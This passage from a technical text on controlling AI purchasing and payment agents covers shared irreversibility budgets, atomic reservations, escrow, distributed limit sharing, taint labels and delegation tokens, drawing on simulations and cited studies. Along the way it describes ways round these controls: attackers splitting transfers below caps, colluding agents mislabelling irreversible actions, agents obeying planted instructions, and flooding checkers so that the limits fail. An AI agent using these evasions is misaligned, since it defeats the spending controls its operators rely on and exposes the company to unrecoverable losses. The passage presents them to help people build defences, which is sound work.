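*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured this problem in a simulation. Each of fifty purchasing agents manages one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit. Their company accepts at most $250,000 of exposure a day, where exposure is the part of an order's value that the company could not recover, for example through a refund.

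The median order is worth about $15,000, and the company can recover 75% of an order's value on average. The simulated day has 1,000 steps. In a normal step, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order. A supplier's price alert raises that chance to 5% for 50 steps. On average, the agents propose about 24 orders outside the alert and 125 during it.

The individual limits allowed every order, and exposure exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs. With an irreversibility budget, exposure stayed within the tolerance in all 300 runs. Under this scheme, trusted software outside the agents adds up the loss each order might cause and refuses any order that would take the total above $250,000. It counts 52% of an order's value as the possible loss, because the unrecoverable part is no larger than that in 95% of cases.

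| Number of agents | Exposure with individual limits only | Exposure with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 times the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

The figure of 0.48 comes from the cautious charge. When the budget is full, the charges add up to 52% of the orders' value, but the average loss is 25% of that value, and 25/52 is about 0.48.

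Mohammadi also tested an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the individual cap. The individual limits let all of it through, and exposure reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared budget let through $459,000, however small the pieces were, because the charge depends on the amount rather than the number of transfers.

A circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once observed losses reach the tolerance, did worse than the budget. Exposure reached 1.03 times the tolerance when losses were visible instantly, and 2.2 times when they were visible 50 steps late. The breaker overshoots even without a delay because an order has already gone out by the time its loss is visible.

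The budget's main drawback is lost work. It allowed all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the orders during it, and some of the blocked orders may have been good purchases. Once the budget was used up, routine orders also had to wait until the next period. Doubling the budget would allow more orders, but exposure exceeded the tolerance in 33% of runs with the doubled budget.

These results come from a simulation, not from a company's real agents. The simulation left out refunds, which would have freed some of the budget, so it probably overstates the lost work. It may also overstate the safety, because Mohammadi designed the charges to match the simulated losses.

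### Pricing actions that may fail together

The scheme's weak point is setting the charges. When Mohammadi halved them, exposure exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, although the accounts showed nothing wrong. When the charges were four times too high, only 5% of the proposed value went ahead. Overcharging is easier to find because people complain when their orders fail, so uncertain charges should be set on the high side.

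An attacker can also disguise the type of an action. Colluding agents that passed off final transfers as refundable moved $1.0 million and exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. Mohammadi's design therefore determines the type from the tool and the request it sends, never from the agent's description, and counts an unrecognised action at the highest rate that could apply.

Correlation is harder to deal with because the event that makes every agent buy may also make the orders harder to cancel. When the alert reduced average recovery from 75% to 25%, exposure exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs. Raising the charges during the alert helped only if the software detected the alert almost at once. A delay of five steps still left 39% of runs over the tolerance, and a delay of ten steps was as bad as no detection.

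A budget that adds up 95th-percentile losses can understate the combined risk, even when the losses are independent. Suppose two payments each have a 4% chance of losing $10,000. The 95th-percentile loss for each is zero, so neither counts against the budget. But the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so the 95th-percentile loss for the pair is $10,000. Mohammadi notes that expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, doesn't have this fault. It would count $8,000 against the budget for each payment.

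Agents are likely to react alike. Mohammadi examined public records of AgentDojo runs in which agents working on different tasks met the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the runs that shared an instruction took the same outside action, and the figure was never below 48%.

Using several different models may not help much. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each trade that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. If *σ*² is the variance of that part and *ρ* the average correlation between models, the variance of the average across *N* models is

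(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, the second term was about half of a single model's variance, so about half of that variance would remain however many models were added. More capable models were more strongly correlated. Pairs from the same provider were not significantly more alike than other pairs, though there were only 21 pairs in total.

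Agents that can see what the others are doing may converge further. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), large groups of agents recommended unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see earlier recommendations, they generally followed the crowd far more than people do and were less able to correct a bad start. Recommending songs and making simulated trades differ greatly from paying suppliers, but a company shouldn't assume that its agents will make independent mistakes.

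### Reserving against several accounts

A reservation protects one user's total if the enforcement point crashes. Mohammadi's procedure extends it to several accounts at once: the agent's, its workflow's and the company's. Before an action with charge *c*, the software checks for each account that

reserved + confirmed + *c* ≤ limit

If any account fails its check, the software refuses the action and changes nothing. Otherwise it adds *c* to the reserved amount in every account. The checks and additions must form one indivisible step. Confirming a payment moves its amount from reserved to confirmed, and cancelling it removes the reservation.

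Suppose two copies of the payments agent, A and B, work on the same supplier run. The limit is $8,000 for each copy, $12,000 for the run and $50,000 for the company. Other work has already used $30,000 of the company's limit. Each payment's charge is its full amount. The table shows the reserved amount followed by the confirmed amount, in thousands of dollars.

| Step | A (limit 8) | B (limit 8) | Run (limit 12) | Company (limit 50) |
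|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reserves $5,000 for payment 1 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 0 | 5, 30 |
| B reserves $4,000 for payment 2 | 5, 0 | 4, 0 | 9, 0 | 9, 30 |
| B proposes payment 3, also $4,000, and the software refuses it | 5, 0 | 4, 0 | 9, 0 | 9, 30 |
| The bank confirms payment 1 | 0, 5 | 4, 0 | 4, 5 | 4, 35 |
| Ana cancels payment 2 before it goes out | 0, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 35 |
| B proposes payment 3 again and reserves $4,000 | 0, 5 | 4, 0 | 4, 5 | 4, 35 |
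| The bank confirms payment 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 4 | 0, 9 | 0, 39 |

When payment 3 was first attempted, B's own account and the company's both had room for it, but it would have taken the run's total to $13,000, which was over the run's limit. Confirming payment 1 didn't free any room, because that money had been spent. Cancelling payment 2 made room for payment 3.

Cancelling a payment is safe only if the payment can no longer go through. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how a timeout can cause overspending even when every calculation stays within the budget. Two subagents each have a budget for one payment. The second makes its payment. The first sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so after a timeout the system returns that share of the budget to the parent. The second subagent receives the share and pays again. Then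 the first subagent's original payment goes through, making three payments on a budget for two.

A longer timeout wouldn't fix this because, as after a crash, the sender can't tell whether the payment went through. Zhu and Wang keep the amount charged until the receiver confirms either the payment or that it hasn't accepted the request and never will. If neither confirmation comes, the amount stays charged permanently. This wastes some of the budget but prevents overspending.

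### Dividing a budget among parallel subagents

A parent agent that starts several subagents can multiply its budget even when the network has no faults. In *Bounded Agents*, a subagent inherits its parent's count of money already spent, which is enough when only one agent works at a time. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* that parallel subagents need a further rule. Suppose the payments agent has $6,000 left and starts three subagents. If each receives "at most what the parent has left", each can spend $6,000, for a total of $18,000.

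Their conservation rule is that the parent's share and its children's shares together must not exceed what remained. If *B* is the remaining budget, *b*₀ the amount the parent keeps and *b*₁ to *b*ₙ the children's shares, then

*b*₀ + *b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*

The proof takes two lines:

1. At a single split, the inequality itself says that the parent and its children hold at most *B* between them.
2. Any child that divides its share follows the same rule, so later splits add nothing and the whole tree holds at most *B*.

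The parent could keep $1,000 and give its subagents $2,000, $2,000 and $1,000. It must set the shares aside in one indivisible step, or two subagents could reserve the same money.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 110 reports about budgets in agent software, 63 of them confirmed overruns, and classifies 11 of the 110 as failures that occur when agents delegate work in parallel. In a small reproduction, a version without proper locking overspent in all 30 runs, while three versions designed to prevent overspending never did. One of the three is written in Rust, whose compiler rejects any program that tries to spend a budget after giving it away.

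The amount of each share also needs checking. An early version of the agent library described in *Concordat* (2026) accepted negative shares, so a parent with $6,000 could have given a child −$1,000 and ended up with $7,000.

The rule also doesn't limit the combined total of separate top-level tasks. *FactGate* (2026), a gateway that limits how much data agents can extract, keeps one account for each top-level task and everything delegated from it, so a second task for the same person gets a new account. The payments agent would have the same gap if Ana started two jobs, so each job's budget has to come out of her daily total, and her total has to count towards the company's.

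Fixed shares leave money unused when the parent guesses badly. One subagent may need $3,000 and have only $2,000, while another finishes without paying anything. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, suggest dividing the budget equally, by expected difficulty or on request, and holding back 10 to 15%. Unused amounts return to a common pool. In 50 test runs with three agents, the shares never added up to more than the total budget. But in one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) used 56,000 before the system stopped it, because the number of tokens a model call uses isn't known until the call ends. The payments agent doesn't have this problem with money, because the amount of a payment is known beforehand.

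In L3M, Amazon's agent runtime, a parent lends part of its budget to each child. The budget, which Eisenach and colleagues call fuel, counts model calls. A parent with 100 calls that lends 30 to each of two children has 40 left, and the runtime refuses a further request for 50 instead of lending the remaining 40. Tripathi and colleagues use the same inequality, but in L3M a retiring child's loan goes back to its parent instead of to a common pool, so no other branch of the tree can use it until the parent lends it again.

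For money, a subagent should return only the part of a loan that it has neither spent nor reserved. If it borrows $3,000, pays out $1,800 and has another $700 reserved for a payment whose outcome is unknown, it should return $500 to its parent. L3M's budget proof doesn't cover repayments, so a company that copies the design should test this step with particular care.

### Counting calls, money or estimated losses

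A cumulative limit also needs a unit.

| Unit | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | Actions that do similar harm, such as changes to suppliers' bank details | A $10 payment and a $50,000 payment count the same |
| Money | Bank transfers and other final payments | A draft order and a signed contract of equal value count the same, and a leaked file has no obvious amount |
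| Estimated irreversible loss | A mixture of refundable and final actions | The estimates may be wrong, or wrong in the same direction |

Limiting the number of steps or turns is a poor substitute for limiting cost. When Khan tested agents this way with a budget of about half a cent, spending reached as much as 1,395% of the budget.

Limiting estimated losses instead of dollars spent allows agents to do more work when their actions differ in how much they could lose. In Mohammadi's simulation with both refundable and final orders, a budget that charged each type separately allowed 1.8 times as much value as a cap on the orders' full price. This ratio fell to 1.2 as the types became more alike. The payments agent would gain little from estimating losses because it mainly makes bank transfers, which are hard to reverse, so its limit should be in dollars. A company has more reason to estimate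 losses if its agents also place orders it can cancel.

Some kinds of harm have no common unit. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for military agents, gives each action an irreversibility score from 0 to 1 and adds up the scores. This requires someone to decide how many deleted records equal one payment. Muruaga avoids this by setting separate ceilings. Zhu and Wang also keep separate totals, and forbid exchanging one for another without specific authority. The payments agent could have a dollar limit on total payments and a limit on the number of changes to bank details, and an unused allowance for one would never permit more of the other.

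### Who may raise a limit

An agent should never be able to raise its own limit, and its parent should be able to raise it only up to what the parent holds. In L3M, a human sets the fuel at the top of the tree. In the military proposal, the commander sets the budget, and the agent has to stop and ask for new authority when the budget runs out.

Mohammadi's design leaves the ordinary limit unchanged even when a person approves more. The approver creates a separate allowance for particular actions, and the accounts record it as an exception. In the simulation, an approver who could release 50 actions per period brought the share of orders that went ahead after the price alert back to 93%, but this added $75,000 in recorded exposure. The approver's own allowance needs a limit too, or an attacker could send every blocked payment for approval.

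For the payments agent, a finance manager could release named invoices that would take payments over the company's total, but Ana couldn't release her own. Requests are likely to arrive together, because the same event that used up the limit prompted them. The approval screen should show the total already requested that day and any email or document the requests have in common. Otherwise, a manager who sees forty separate $10,000 requests may approve each one without noticing that they all stem from the same forged notice.

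### Stopping one agent from using everyone's allowance

A shared limit lets one busy or compromised agent block all the others. Dividing the limit equally would prevent this, but the shares could be too small to be useful. In the simulated fleet, an equal share of the $250,000 limit is $5,000 per agent, but the charge for a median order is about $7,800, so most agents couldn't place one typical order.

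Overlapping caps work better. Mohammadi capped each agent at 5% of the budget, or $12,500. Fifty such caps add up to 250% of the budget, so they don't guarantee any agent a share. In the splitting attack, this cut the amount moved from $459,000 to $200,000. The limit also held against 40 colluding agents.

Caps on whole workflows help in the same way. When one workflow misbehaved, a neighbouring one completed 48% of its work under a single shared budget, and 89% when each workflow could use at most 60% of the total. For the payments agent, the company could cap each supplier run at half the daily total and reserve a small amount for urgent payments such as wages and tax.

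An agent can also block others by reserving money and never spending it. Reservations should expire if the payment hasn't been sent. Once the payment has been sent, letting the reservation expire would bring back the timeout fault that Zhu and Wang describe, so it has to stay in place until the bank responds. Capping how much each agent can have reserved at one time limits the harm in the meantime.

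## Sharing counts and labels among enforcement points

Mohammadi's reservation procedure works as long as one component holds every total. A company with many agents often runs several enforcement points, here called gateways, so that a fault in one doesn't stop all work. Each gateway then has to account for what the others have allowed.

### Two gateways and one balance

Suppose the company limits payments across all staff to $50,000 a day and has already paid out $45,000. Two gateways each receive a proposed $4,000 payment at almost the same moment.

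| Step | Gateway 1 | Gateway 2 | Stored total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the total | | $45,000 |
| 2 | | Reads the total | $45,000 |
| 3 | Allows its payment and adds $4,000 | | $49,000 |
| 4 | | Allows its payment and adds $4,000 | $53,000 |

Each gateway's check was correct for the total it had read, but together the payments exceeded the limit by $3,000. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) calls this fault stale authorization. A database may not detect the conflict, because the payments can come from different bank accounts and so change different records, and they conflict only through the total that both checks read.

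In Peng's test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. Without coordination, about 80 went through. Using a standard policy engine did not help, because the application gave it an outdated total. With coordination, exactly 50 went through.

A long delay between the check and the record makes the race more likely. In Khan's small reproduction, three subagents each checked a shared budget of 60 units, called a model and then recorded the cost. All three passed the check before any had recorded a cost, so together they spent 69 units.

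The remedy is again to check and reserve in one atomic (indivisible) step. A gateway can do this with a single conditional command to a shared store, such as "reserve $4,000 if that keeps the total of reserved and confirmed payments at or below $50,000". Gateway 2's command would fail because the total would already be $49,000. *Agent libOS* (2026) calls a check that reserves nothing a preflight check. Such a check is still useful for rejecting early any requests that would exceed the limit, but a gateway shouldn't allow a payment because of it.

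Peng also ran a scripted purchasing workflow through two existing tools. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checked each agent's daily cost limit and recorded the charge in one step, and the limit held in every run. But the same set-up checked team budgets and stock before a delay and updated them afterwards, and about 13 of the 72 purchases it completed were no longer valid. With Omnigent, the figure was 41 of 108. Both results depend on how Peng connected the tools to the database, so they show the effect of the order of steps and shouldn't be used to rank the products.

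### What to lock, and for how long

The atomic step should cover as little as possible. Peng compared one lock for the whole system with a separate lock for each budget, using 32 clients and 16 budgets. When each protected step took 10 milliseconds, the system processed 53 operations a second with the single lock and 86 with separate locks. Without that delay, the single lock was slightly faster because it required less bookkeeping.

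A gateway should never hold a lock while a person decides. In another of Peng's tests, one transfer waited a second for approval. When the gateway held a single lock during the wait, none of 16 unrelated transfers could finish until it ended. Releasing the lock and checking again after the approval let the unrelated transfers finish, but a competing transfer used up the money first, so the approval could not be used. Reserving the amount when the agent asked for approval avoided both problems. Real approvals take minutes or hours, which makes the reservation more important.

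O'Neil designed this solution for stock levels and other totals that many slow transactions change at once (*The Escrow Transactional Method*, 1986). An amount set aside works like the reservations described earlier, except that a successful transaction may use only part of it and return the rest.

While transactions are pending, the database tracks the lowest and highest values the total could reach, and tests each request against the worse one. Suppose Ana has $10,000 left of her limit, and a $4,000 payment and a $1,000 refund are pending. Her remaining limit could fall to $6,000, if only the payment succeeds, or rise to $11,000, if only the refund does. A further payment of $6,500 therefore fails. Once the refund arrives, the lowest possible value is $7,000 and the payment passes.

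Each request gets an immediate answer, so transactions can't deadlock. If a connection is lost, only the amount set aside is unavailable. O'Neil compares this to a company that puts money into an escrow account for an overseas deal and continues its other business while the telephone lines are down.

Escrow also helps when Ana's total and the company's total are on different machines, which makes it hard to update both in a single atomic step. The gateway can reserve against Ana's total first and then against the company's, and cancel the first reservation if the second fails. In between, Ana's total is too high, which may cause an unnecessary refusal but can't cause overspending. The gateway must have both reservations before it contacts the bank.

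### Four ways to share a limit

Escrow makes each decision safe, but the company still has to choose where to keep the allowance. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) describes the problem for network traffic. A provider with ten data centres wants to limit a customer to 100 megabits per second. If every centre enforces the full limit, the customer can use 1,000, but if each enforces a tenth of it, a customer whose traffic all arrives at one centre gets only 10.

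| Design | Delay for each payment | When a gateway loses contact | Unused allowance | Can payments exceed the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central counter | A round trip every time | It can allow nothing | None | No |
| Fixed shares | None | It continues within its share | Large when demand is uneven | No |
| Leased shares, topped up | Usually none, with a round trip when the share runs low | It continues until its share runs out | Some, including whatever an unreachable gateway holds | No |
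| Periodic synchronisation | None | It continues with an ageing total | None | Yes |

A central counter is the simplest choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common compromise, in which a small gateway beside each agent checks local rules and a central gateway enforces the budgets that agents share. The central gateway can slow agents down, and if it fails, every shared budget becomes unavailable. The company can reduce that risk with a standby, as long as it has every reservation before it takes over.

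Dividing a limit into fixed shares wastes the most of it. Raghavan and colleagues tested ten servers that each had a tenth of the total limit. When demand moved to four of them, the other six servers' shares went unused. Equal shares can also be too small for a single payment. In the simulated fleet, a share of $2,500 at each of 20 gateways wouldn't cover a $4,000 payment. In an extreme case, Khan split the 60 units into three shares of 20, but each model call had to reserve 31, so every subagent was refused and no units were spent.

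Leased shares keep the speed of fixed shares but let the allowance move. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, built a version called the bounded counter. It treats the room left under a cap as rights to spend, and divides them among replicas, which here are the gateways. At any time, a gateway holds

rights = initial share + received from others − given to others − spent

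A gateway may use or transfer only rights that it holds. It records its own use and outgoing transfers at once, so its figures can be missing only incoming transfers that haven't arrived yet. It may therefore underestimate its rights but never overestimates them, and the gateways together can't exceed the cap.

Suppose three gateways each hold $4,000 in spending rights and gateway 1 receives a payment of $5,000. It must wait for gateway 2 to transfer $1,000 in rights before it can allow the payment. To make such delays rare, a gateway that is running low requests rights in advance from one that has more, for half the difference between their balances. Each request includes the amount the gateway has already received from that donor, so a repeated message doesn't cause a second transfer.

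Balegas and colleagues ran the counter in three Amazon data centres, with round trips of roughly 80 to 160 milliseconds between them. Operations on their faster version took about 2 milliseconds longer than on an ordinary counter that enforced no limit across sites. A few operations took much longer because a replica had to fetch rights, mostly when the counter was nearly exhausted. With a single strongly consistent database, clients in other regions had to wait for the long round trip on every operation.

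If the network splits, gateways on each side can keep using their rights but can't exchange any with the other side, so no gateway can take over the rights of one it can't reach. Putting an expiry time on a gateway's share, which makes it a lease, stops an isolated gateway from spending after, say, 14:00, but the company still won't know how much it spent before then. Until the company has read that gateway's log or asked the bank, it should count the whole lease as spent.

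### How far a delayed total can overshoot

Under periodic synchronisation, each gateway decides from its own copy of the total and regularly exchanges updates with the others. Suppose there are *N* gateways, each allows at most *r* dollars per second, and no copy is more than *t* seconds old. The excess has a simple limit:

1. Let *x* be the moment when payments first reach the cap. Until then, the true total is below it.
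2. A gateway that decides more than *t* seconds after *x* has a copy that includes the payment made at *x*. Its copy shows that the cap has been reached, so it refuses.
3. Any excess therefore comes from payments between *x* and *x* + *t*. In that time, the gateways can allow at most *N* × *r* × *t*.

With 20 gateways, $500 per second at each, and copies up to 2 seconds old, the excess is at most 20 × 500 × 2 = $20,000. The company's agents could pay out $70,000 against a cap of $50,000. To guarantee that payments stay within the cap, the gateways would have to stop at $30,000, which could leave $20,000 unused.

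The formula holds only if each gateway enforces a firm limit of $1,000 in any two seconds, which would rule out a single payment of $4,000. If each gateway instead uses a token bucket with a capacity of $5,000, it can allow $6,000 in two seconds, and the bound rises to $120,000. The age *t* has to include both the interval between updates and the time an update takes to arrive.

During a network failure, *t* keeps growing. After ten minutes without updates, the bound in the first example is $6 million. Each gateway should therefore track the age of the oldest update it relies on and stop allowing payments when that age exceeds a set maximum.

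Raghavan and colleagues point out that no distributed limiter can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly responsive, because information about demand takes time to travel. One of their two methods still held a limit of 50 megabits per second across 490 limiters, while the other failed to hold it with more than 50 limiters. A short burst above the limit matters little for network traffic, which slows down afterwards, but money that has left the company's account may not be recoverable.

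### What sharing costs in agent gateways

Most published figures come from gateways that limit the use of language models. One of them, LiteLLM, keeps its shared counters in Redis, a fast in-memory store. LiteLLM's *What Needs Redis* explains that without Redis, four worker processes with a limit of 100 requests a minute together let through 400. Jaffer (2026), in *Making the AI Gateway Resilient to Redis Failures*, puts the added delay at under 10 milliseconds while Redis is healthy.

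Busy gateways often accept some error to avoid even that. *Improve Rate Limiting Accuracy Across Gateway Instances*, a guide to another gateway, says instances can contact Redis for every request or synchronise at intervals of a tenth of a second or more, and calls the second option practical for heavy traffic. According to daily.dev, Databricks changed its rate limiter so that clients decide locally and report about every 100 milliseconds. The slowest requests became roughly ten times faster, with about 5% overshoot. Databricks also moved its counters into memory and changed its algorithm, so delayed reporting may account for only part of the gain.

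Mohammadi's figure of 2.6 microseconds for a reservation and its confirmation is for one machine working in memory, without disk writes or coordination, so it is a poor guide to how long several gateways would take. Evaluating the policy may take longer than sharing the count. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) estimates tens to hundreds of milliseconds for checks that consider the task, the chain of delegation and the origin of arguments. It also warns that attackers can exploit old decisions that are reused without checking the context again. AWS provides the evaluation time of history-dependent rules as a metric, so customers can measure their own.

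For the payments agent, none of these delays matters much. It makes perhaps a few hundred payments a day, and each follows several model calls that take seconds. The company therefore has little reason to let spending exceed its limit to save a tenth of a second. Periodic synchronisation better suits limits on model requests or database queries.

### Labels merge easily but can arrive late

Taint labels behave differently from totals when gateways keep separate copies. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a small record for each task that holds the highest data sensitivity so far, whether an approval has occurred, and the number of steps. Suppose two gateways start with the same record, which shows six steps, and then temporarily lose contact.

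| Value | Gateway 1 | Gateway 2 | Correct result | How to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sensitivity | Confidential | Public | Confidential | Take the higher |
| Steps | 8 | 9 | 11 | Add the steps since the split |
| Approval | Approved | Withdrawn later | Withdrawn | Find out which came last |

Sensitivity is easy to merge because it only rises. Taint labels are also easy, since gateways only add them and the merged set is the union of the copies. In both cases, updates can arrive in any order or more than once without changing the result. The step count is harder to merge. If two copies hold 9 and 8, taking the larger gives 9 and adding them gives 17, and both are wrong. Balegas and colleagues' counter solves this by giving each replica its own entry, which only that replica may increase. Other replicas keep the largest value they have seen for each entry, and the total is the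 sum of the entries.

But gateways can merge their copies correctly and still fail to enforce a rule. Suppose they exchange labels every two seconds. At 09:10:00 the agent reads the payroll file through gateway 1, which marks Ana as "exposed". At 09:10:01 another of Ana's agents asks gateway 2 to email a supplier. Gateway 2's copy still shows "clean", so it allows the email. A second later both copies show "exposed", but the email has already gone out. The overshoot bound doesn't help here, because one email can contain the whole payroll file.

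The gateways can prevent this by recording the label before releasing the data. Gateway 1 sends every other gateway a request to mark Ana as "exposed", waits for their replies, and only then gives the agent the file. This delays confidential reads, which are probably rarer than emails. To prevent one broken gateway from blocking all these reads, each gateway can be allowed to treat Ana as "clean" only while it holds a two-second, renewable lease. Gateway 1 then waits for each gateway only until it replies or its lease expires, with a margin for clock differences. A central label store is simpler, if every gateway writes to it before releasing a confidential file and reads it before sending an external message.

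A request can also carry its label. If the agent that read the payroll file starts a subagent, and the subagent's request to gateway 2 includes "confidential", gateway 2 can block the email without querying another component. The label only reaches requests along that path. Ana's other agent never touched the payroll file, so its request carries no such label, even though the confidentiality rule groups events by user and should block it. Carried labels suit the rule on bank details better, because it depends on whether untrusted text influenced a particular action.

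Clearing a label breaks the assumption that labels are only ever added. If a reviewer removes "exposed" from one copy, the next merge with an older copy brings it back. The company can give each exposure its own number and keep one list of exposures and another of cleared exposures. Entries are never removed from either list, so copies merge safely. A gateway that hasn't received a clearance blocks a little longer than necessary. An old clearance doesn't cover a new exposure, because the new exposure has a different number.

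Approvals are riskier to copy, because a gateway that has missed the withdrawal of an approval will let the payment through. LiteLLM describes the same fault with access keys. Without shared state, a revoked key still works on every worker that didn't process the revocation. Two gateways with copies of one unused approval could also pay the invoice twice, as forked sessions could, so using up an approval must be atomic.

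### What each rule needs, and what to do in an outage

The company's three rules need different arrangements, both in normal operation and when a gateway can't reach the shared state.

| Rule | What must be up to date | Arrangement | During an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality rule | Whether the user is "exposed", before each external message | Record the label everywhere, or in a central store, before releasing the file | Block external messages and confidential reads, and allow other reads |
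| Spending rule | The user's total, when reserving | One home for each user's total | Block payments, except from money already leased to that gateway |
| Approval rule | Withdrawals and used approvals; a late approval is harmless | One home for each invoice, where an approval is used up atomically | Block payments above $1,000 |

A "home" is one server that handles every request about a particular user or invoice in sequence. This suits Ana's $10,000 limit better than leases, which would split the limit among 20 gateways and leave $500 at each. Balegas and colleagues' faster version routes requests this way within each data centre. When a server fails or joins, two servers may briefly handle the same counter. The database then accepts only the first write, which keeps the count correct. The company's $50,000 total can also have one home, or the company can lease parts of it to gateways in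 different regions.

Many gateways do the opposite and keep accepting requests during an outage. sofatutor's *Distributed Rate Limiting* describes a language model proxy that falls back to separate in-memory counters when Redis is unavailable. That may be sensible for model requests, but with 20 payment gateways it could turn a $50,000 limit into a $1 million one. Raghavan and colleagues suggest a more cautious fallback, in which each disconnected limiter enforces an equal fraction of the limit. This works for a rate, but it is safe for a daily total only if the company sets the shares aside beforehand. Otherwise, if one gateway had allowed $45,000 before the failure, the other 19 could still allow $2,500 each, another $47,500 in total.

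A shared store that is slow can do more damage than one that is down. Jaffer describes how 100 copies of LiteLLM could each wait up to 30 seconds for a slow Redis server and then all query the backup database at once, overloading it too. LiteLLM now stops calling Redis after five failures in a row and uses the database for a minute before trying Redis again. A payments gateway could do the same, as long as the database has every reservation. If it doesn't, the gateway should quickly refuse the payment with a message to try again later.

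The harm from blocking depends on what is blocked. Delaying most supplier invoices by an hour does almost no harm, because they are due in days or weeks. Late wages, or a missed payment that holds up a delivery, can do far more harm than a delay to the average invoice. Stopping external email may be the most disruptive of the three, since it affects people whose work has nothing to do with payroll. The company can weigh this harm against the loss it might suffer by allowing unchecked actions, but it shouldn't assume that outages and attacks are independent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that an attacker could flood the checking system with borderline requests. If the gateways allowed everything when overloaded, the attacker could disable the limits this way.

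The company can reduce this drawback by leasing its reserve for urgent payments to one gateway. Leasing out $5,000 of the $50,000 leaves $45,000 for ordinary work. That gateway would need its own copy of the list of urgent invoices, and no other gateway should be able to pay them. A finance manager can pay anything larger through the bank's website. Peng's guarantee covers only changes that pass through the enforcement system, so somebody has to enter those manual payments in the log before the agents resume. Otherwise, the gateways will restart with totals that are too low and may pay the same invoices again.

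## Passing history between organisations

Gateways within one company can share totals and labels because the company runs all of them. But when the payments agent deals with a supplier's agent, part of the relevant history belongs to the supplier. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by Australia's industry department, calls this cross-organisational opacity. Neither company can inspect the other's agents, and each company's logs, identities and monitoring stop at its own boundary.

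### One request to a supplier and back

Suppose Acme's invoice 20 charges twice for delivery, and Ana asks the payments agent to get it corrected.

1. The company's enforcement point checks the outgoing message against the confidentiality rule. If Ana is "exposed", it blocks the message.
2. The payments agent asks Acme's billing agent for a corrected invoice.
3. Acme's agent asks a freight firm's agent what it delivered. The company can't observe this exchange.
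4. Acme's agent returns an invoice for $3,000 and a statement that the goods have arrived.
5. Ana approves the invoice, and the payments agent pays it.

| Fact | Who needs it | What they can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request comes from the company | Acme | A token that the company signed | Whether Ana asked for it or planted text prompted it |
| The agent may agree to a new price | Acme | A signed statement of the agent's authority | Whether the company has since reduced that authority |
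| The invoice comes from Acme | The company | Acme's signature | What Acme's agent read before it set the amount |
| The goods have arrived | The company | A receipt from the freight firm, if it signs one | Acme's own statement |
| Acme will protect any data it receives | The company | The contract | What Acme's agent does with the data |

An agent can act on out-of-date authority without anyone being dishonest. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company's practical remedy is then the marketplace's dispute process.

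### What current mechanisms carry

A request could carry four kinds of information: identity (who is acting), the delegation chain (on whose authority, and through which agents), action history (what those agents have done) and taint (which sources influenced the request). Current mechanisms handle identity well and delegation partly, but they carry little action history and almost no taint.

AgentCore's signed workload token contains the session identifier, the original caller and an ordered list of the AgentCore services that the request has passed through. It expires after 15 minutes. The past events stay in AgentCore's records, and the token only identifies the session to look up. The token works within one AWS account and region, so it can't extend the session to Acme's systems. Acme also couldn't read the token, because AWS makes it opaque to everyone who handles it.

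OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, provides a more portable record. Its token exchange standard, RFC 8693 (2020), defines an actor claim, which names the party acting for the token's subject. Actor claims can be nested, so if the payments agent starts a subagent to deal with Acme, the token can name Ana as the subject, the subagent as the current actor and the payments agent as an earlier actor. However, recipients must base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are informational, so the standard doesn't support a rule such as "refuse requests that passed through an unknown agent". The chain also doesn't record what each actor read or did.

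The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on a token that preserves a request's context as the request passes through an organisation's services. The token described in *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) includes a transaction identifier, the principal, the purpose and fixed details, such as which shares to buy and how many. The July 2026 revision has the working group's consensus but isn't yet a standard. Services must pass the token on unmodified, so they can't add a taint label if the request becomes tainted partway through. They must also reject tokens from outside their own trust domain, which is roughly one organisation's systems.

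Other drafts try to extend this design. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, adds an optional claim about the agent and its constraints, and Liu and Ni (2026), in *Cross-domain Transaction Tokens*, propose tokens that work across trust domains. Fletcher, Kasselman and O'Dell (2026), in *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining*, instead keep the token inside the company and send a substitute:

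1. The payments agent presents its transaction token to the company's authorisation server.
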